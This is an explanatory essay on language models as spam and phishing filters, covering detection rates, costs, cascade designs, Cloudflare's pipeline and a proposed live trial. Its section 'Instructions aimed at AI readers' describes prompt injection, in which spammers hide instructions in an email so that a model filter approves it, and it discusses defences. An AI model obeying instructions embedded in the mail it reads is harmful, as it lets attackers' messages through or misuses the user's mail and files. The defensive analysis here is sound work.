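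Language models vary widely in how much phishing they catch. *Can MLLMs Detect Phishing?* (2025) tested seven models on one set of phishing messages. GPT-4o caught 0.2% of them, GPT-5 caught 28.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 99.0%. These rates don't account for legitimate emails wrongly flagged, so a model that called every email phishing would score 100%.

Even a low false positive rate in these experiments is high for a mail service. Llama marked 0.2% of legitimate messages as spam, or one in 500, which is 500 times the maximum in Microsoft's service targets. The tests are also far too small to measure a rate as low as that maximum. Like the image classifiers, these models could safely contribute to a message's score but not determine it alone.

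### Why phishing is easier to recognise than spam

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) tested how well two language models, neither trained for the task, could sort 23,100 emails into phishing, spam and valid mail. The emails were 3,300 real messages and six rewritten versions of each. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 2.5 72B, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

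Gemini and Qwen both did well on phishing, with F1 scores of .939 and .893. F1 is high only if a detector catches most of the phishing and rarely mislabels other mail as phishing. Neither model scored above .43 on spam. Gemini recognised only 29% of the spam and classified 4,930 spam messages as valid mail.

The models may have understood those messages. A phishing message usually contains a deception that a careful stranger can notice. But an advertisement or conference invitation may be honest, and whether it is spam depends on whether the recipient asked for it or wants it. Toth and colleagues make the same point about their own labels, and Cormack and Lynam had the same difficulty with Enron's mail. Reasoning about the text cannot replace the information in users' reports.

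Giving Gemini information about the sender, links and attachments reduced the number of valid messages it mistook for phishing from 398 to 215 and raised its phishing score to .958. But the researchers had allowed only deceptive or invented domains in the rewritten phishing, while rewritten spam and valid mail could use real company domains, so some of the improvement came from the design of the test. The extra information also made both models miss more spam, probably because a real company's address makes an unwanted advertisement look respectable.

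The experiment also gives a reason to be careful with old test collections. Qwen did worse on unseen private mail than on the public messages, which the researchers took as a sign that its training text had included the public ones. Gemini still did well on the private mail. Its output repeatedly contradicted the "phishing" label on one message from a public collection, and the researchers discovered that the message was a genuine inquiry from someone at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

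### What it costs to read every message

Hakim and colleagues found that Llama cost about $64 per million emails and typically delayed each message by 4.6 seconds. At that price, reading the nearly 15 billion unwanted messages that Gmail blocked each day in 2023 would cost about $960,000 a day, or $350 million a year. Google would pay less on its own computers but would still have little reason to use a large language model on spam that a blocklist can reject for almost nothing.

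*JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models with Jev 1.13, which returns only a choice and a confidence value instead of text. Jev was the most accurate and the cheapest, at about $15 per million decisions, but it was right only 79.7% of the time. The results imply that it flagged about 290 of 760 legitimate emails, or 38%.

This is weak evidence about whether such models can understand email, because the researchers' records did not include the text of the messages. The models received only the sender's address, the subject line and a few facts such as the number of spelling mistakes and whether there was a link, so they could not judge what the sender was asking for.

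A filter can save money by using its most expensive model only where cheaper checks are unsure. In the system proposed by Berjawi and colleagues, a simple classifier first examines a message's links and estimates the probability p that it is spam. The program then calculates how uncertain that estimate is:

U = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

U is 1 when p is .5 and falls towards 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. If p is .99, U is about .08 and the program can act on the links alone. If p is .7, U is about .88, so the program passes the text to DistilBERT, a small language model trained on labelled mail, and averages the two estimates. A message without links always goes to DistilBERT.

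This arrangement resembles Gmail's design from 2006, which used a statistical filter only for domains of doubtful reputation. The new system's F1 score, averaged over spam and legitimate mail, was .986 on test mail that resembled its training mail, and .950 and .944 on two collections it had not trained on.

### Instructions aimed at AI readers

Unlike a word-counting filter, a language model used as a spam filter may follow instructions contained in an email. The model receives both its operator's question and the email as text, and it may fail to keep them apart. A spammer can therefore include instructions meant for the model instead of the human reader, in the hope that it will follow them and approve the message. With a Bayesian filter, a spammer could add words typical of legitimate email to outweigh the other evidence.

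The damage a spammer's instruction can do depends on what the model is allowed to do. If the model can only return a spam score, a successful instruction lets one message through, which is no worse than an ordinary false negative. An AI assistant that reads someone's mail and can also send replies or open files could do far more harm. This supports Drexler's case for giving a system broad knowledge but a narrow task.

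Designers can also keep a language model from deciding the verdict. In Hakim and colleagues' detector, a score based on fixed rules and similarity to known phishing determines the verdict, and a language model then writes an explanation that cannot change it. Gmail and Microsoft use sender reputation, which also offers some protection because text addressed to a model does not improve the sending domain's record. Reputation helps less when the message comes from a hijacked account.

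### How much reputation and retraining still do

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and email, uses language models to improve its older methods instead of replacing them. Cloudflare's *From reactive to proactive* (2026) describes the process:

1. A language model sorts millions of unwanted emails into detailed categories, such as fake prize notices and messages that imitate a business making a sales offer.
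2. Analysts look for categories that are growing or that the existing filters handle badly, and collect examples.
3. They train a small model for that one kind of message, and keep retraining it as the wording changes.
4. The filter combines the small model's score with the sender's reputation, the behaviour of the links and other evidence.

The language model helps people notice new kinds of spam before customers complain, and the small model does the fast, repetitive work. Customers' reports of missed phishing disguised as sales offers fell from an average of 965 a day in the third quarter of 2025 to 769 in the fourth. Cloudflare says they fell by a further two thirds in early 2026. It does not say how many such messages attackers sent in each period, so some of the decline may have had other causes than the filter.

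A test with changing attacks also suggests that filters still need updates. *EvoMail* (2025) reports that every filter it tested became less accurate as spam tactics changed over three phases. The system it proposes, which generates new attacks and learns from its own failures, declined least. Its chance of rating a random spam message as more suspicious than a random legitimate one fell 4.7 percentage points, from 96.4% to 91.7%, while the other filters fell 6.1 to 7.0 points.

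Filters based on word counts still caught most rewritten phishing when their training mail was current, and headers were still enough to identify most of the rewritten spam in the SpamAssassin test. The evidence therefore doesn't support the strong version of the fourth view, in which filters without general reasoning stop working once spam is fluent. A weaker version has better support, because personal messages from new senders can get past an ordinary filter almost every time, and a language model can judge the request in such a message before anyone has reported it.

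No published test shows how often that happens in live mail, or how much harm it prevents. A large provider could find out by taking a random sample of incoming messages, all newer than the language model's training text, and running each through several detectors in the order the messages arrived:

- a text filter that nobody updates during the test
- the same filter, retrained every hour
- the reputation scores for senders and links, without the text
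- a language model with no training on sorted mail, which sees only the text
- the retrained filter and the reputation scores together, with and without the language model

Every detector would need the same limit on false positives, and people would have to label the sample without seeing the detectors' verdicts. The provider should count misses separately for the first messages of each new campaign and for those that arrive an hour or a day later. If the language model catches many first messages that the retrained filter and the reputation scores both miss, general reasoning does something that the older methods cannot. If the older methods begin to catch the campaign within minutes, before many people have read the messages, general reasoning adds much less.

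The provider would then have to turn on each combined filter for a different random group of accounts. Spammers have no reason to work around a detector that never blocks their mail, so only a live trial would show how long the language model's advantage lasts.
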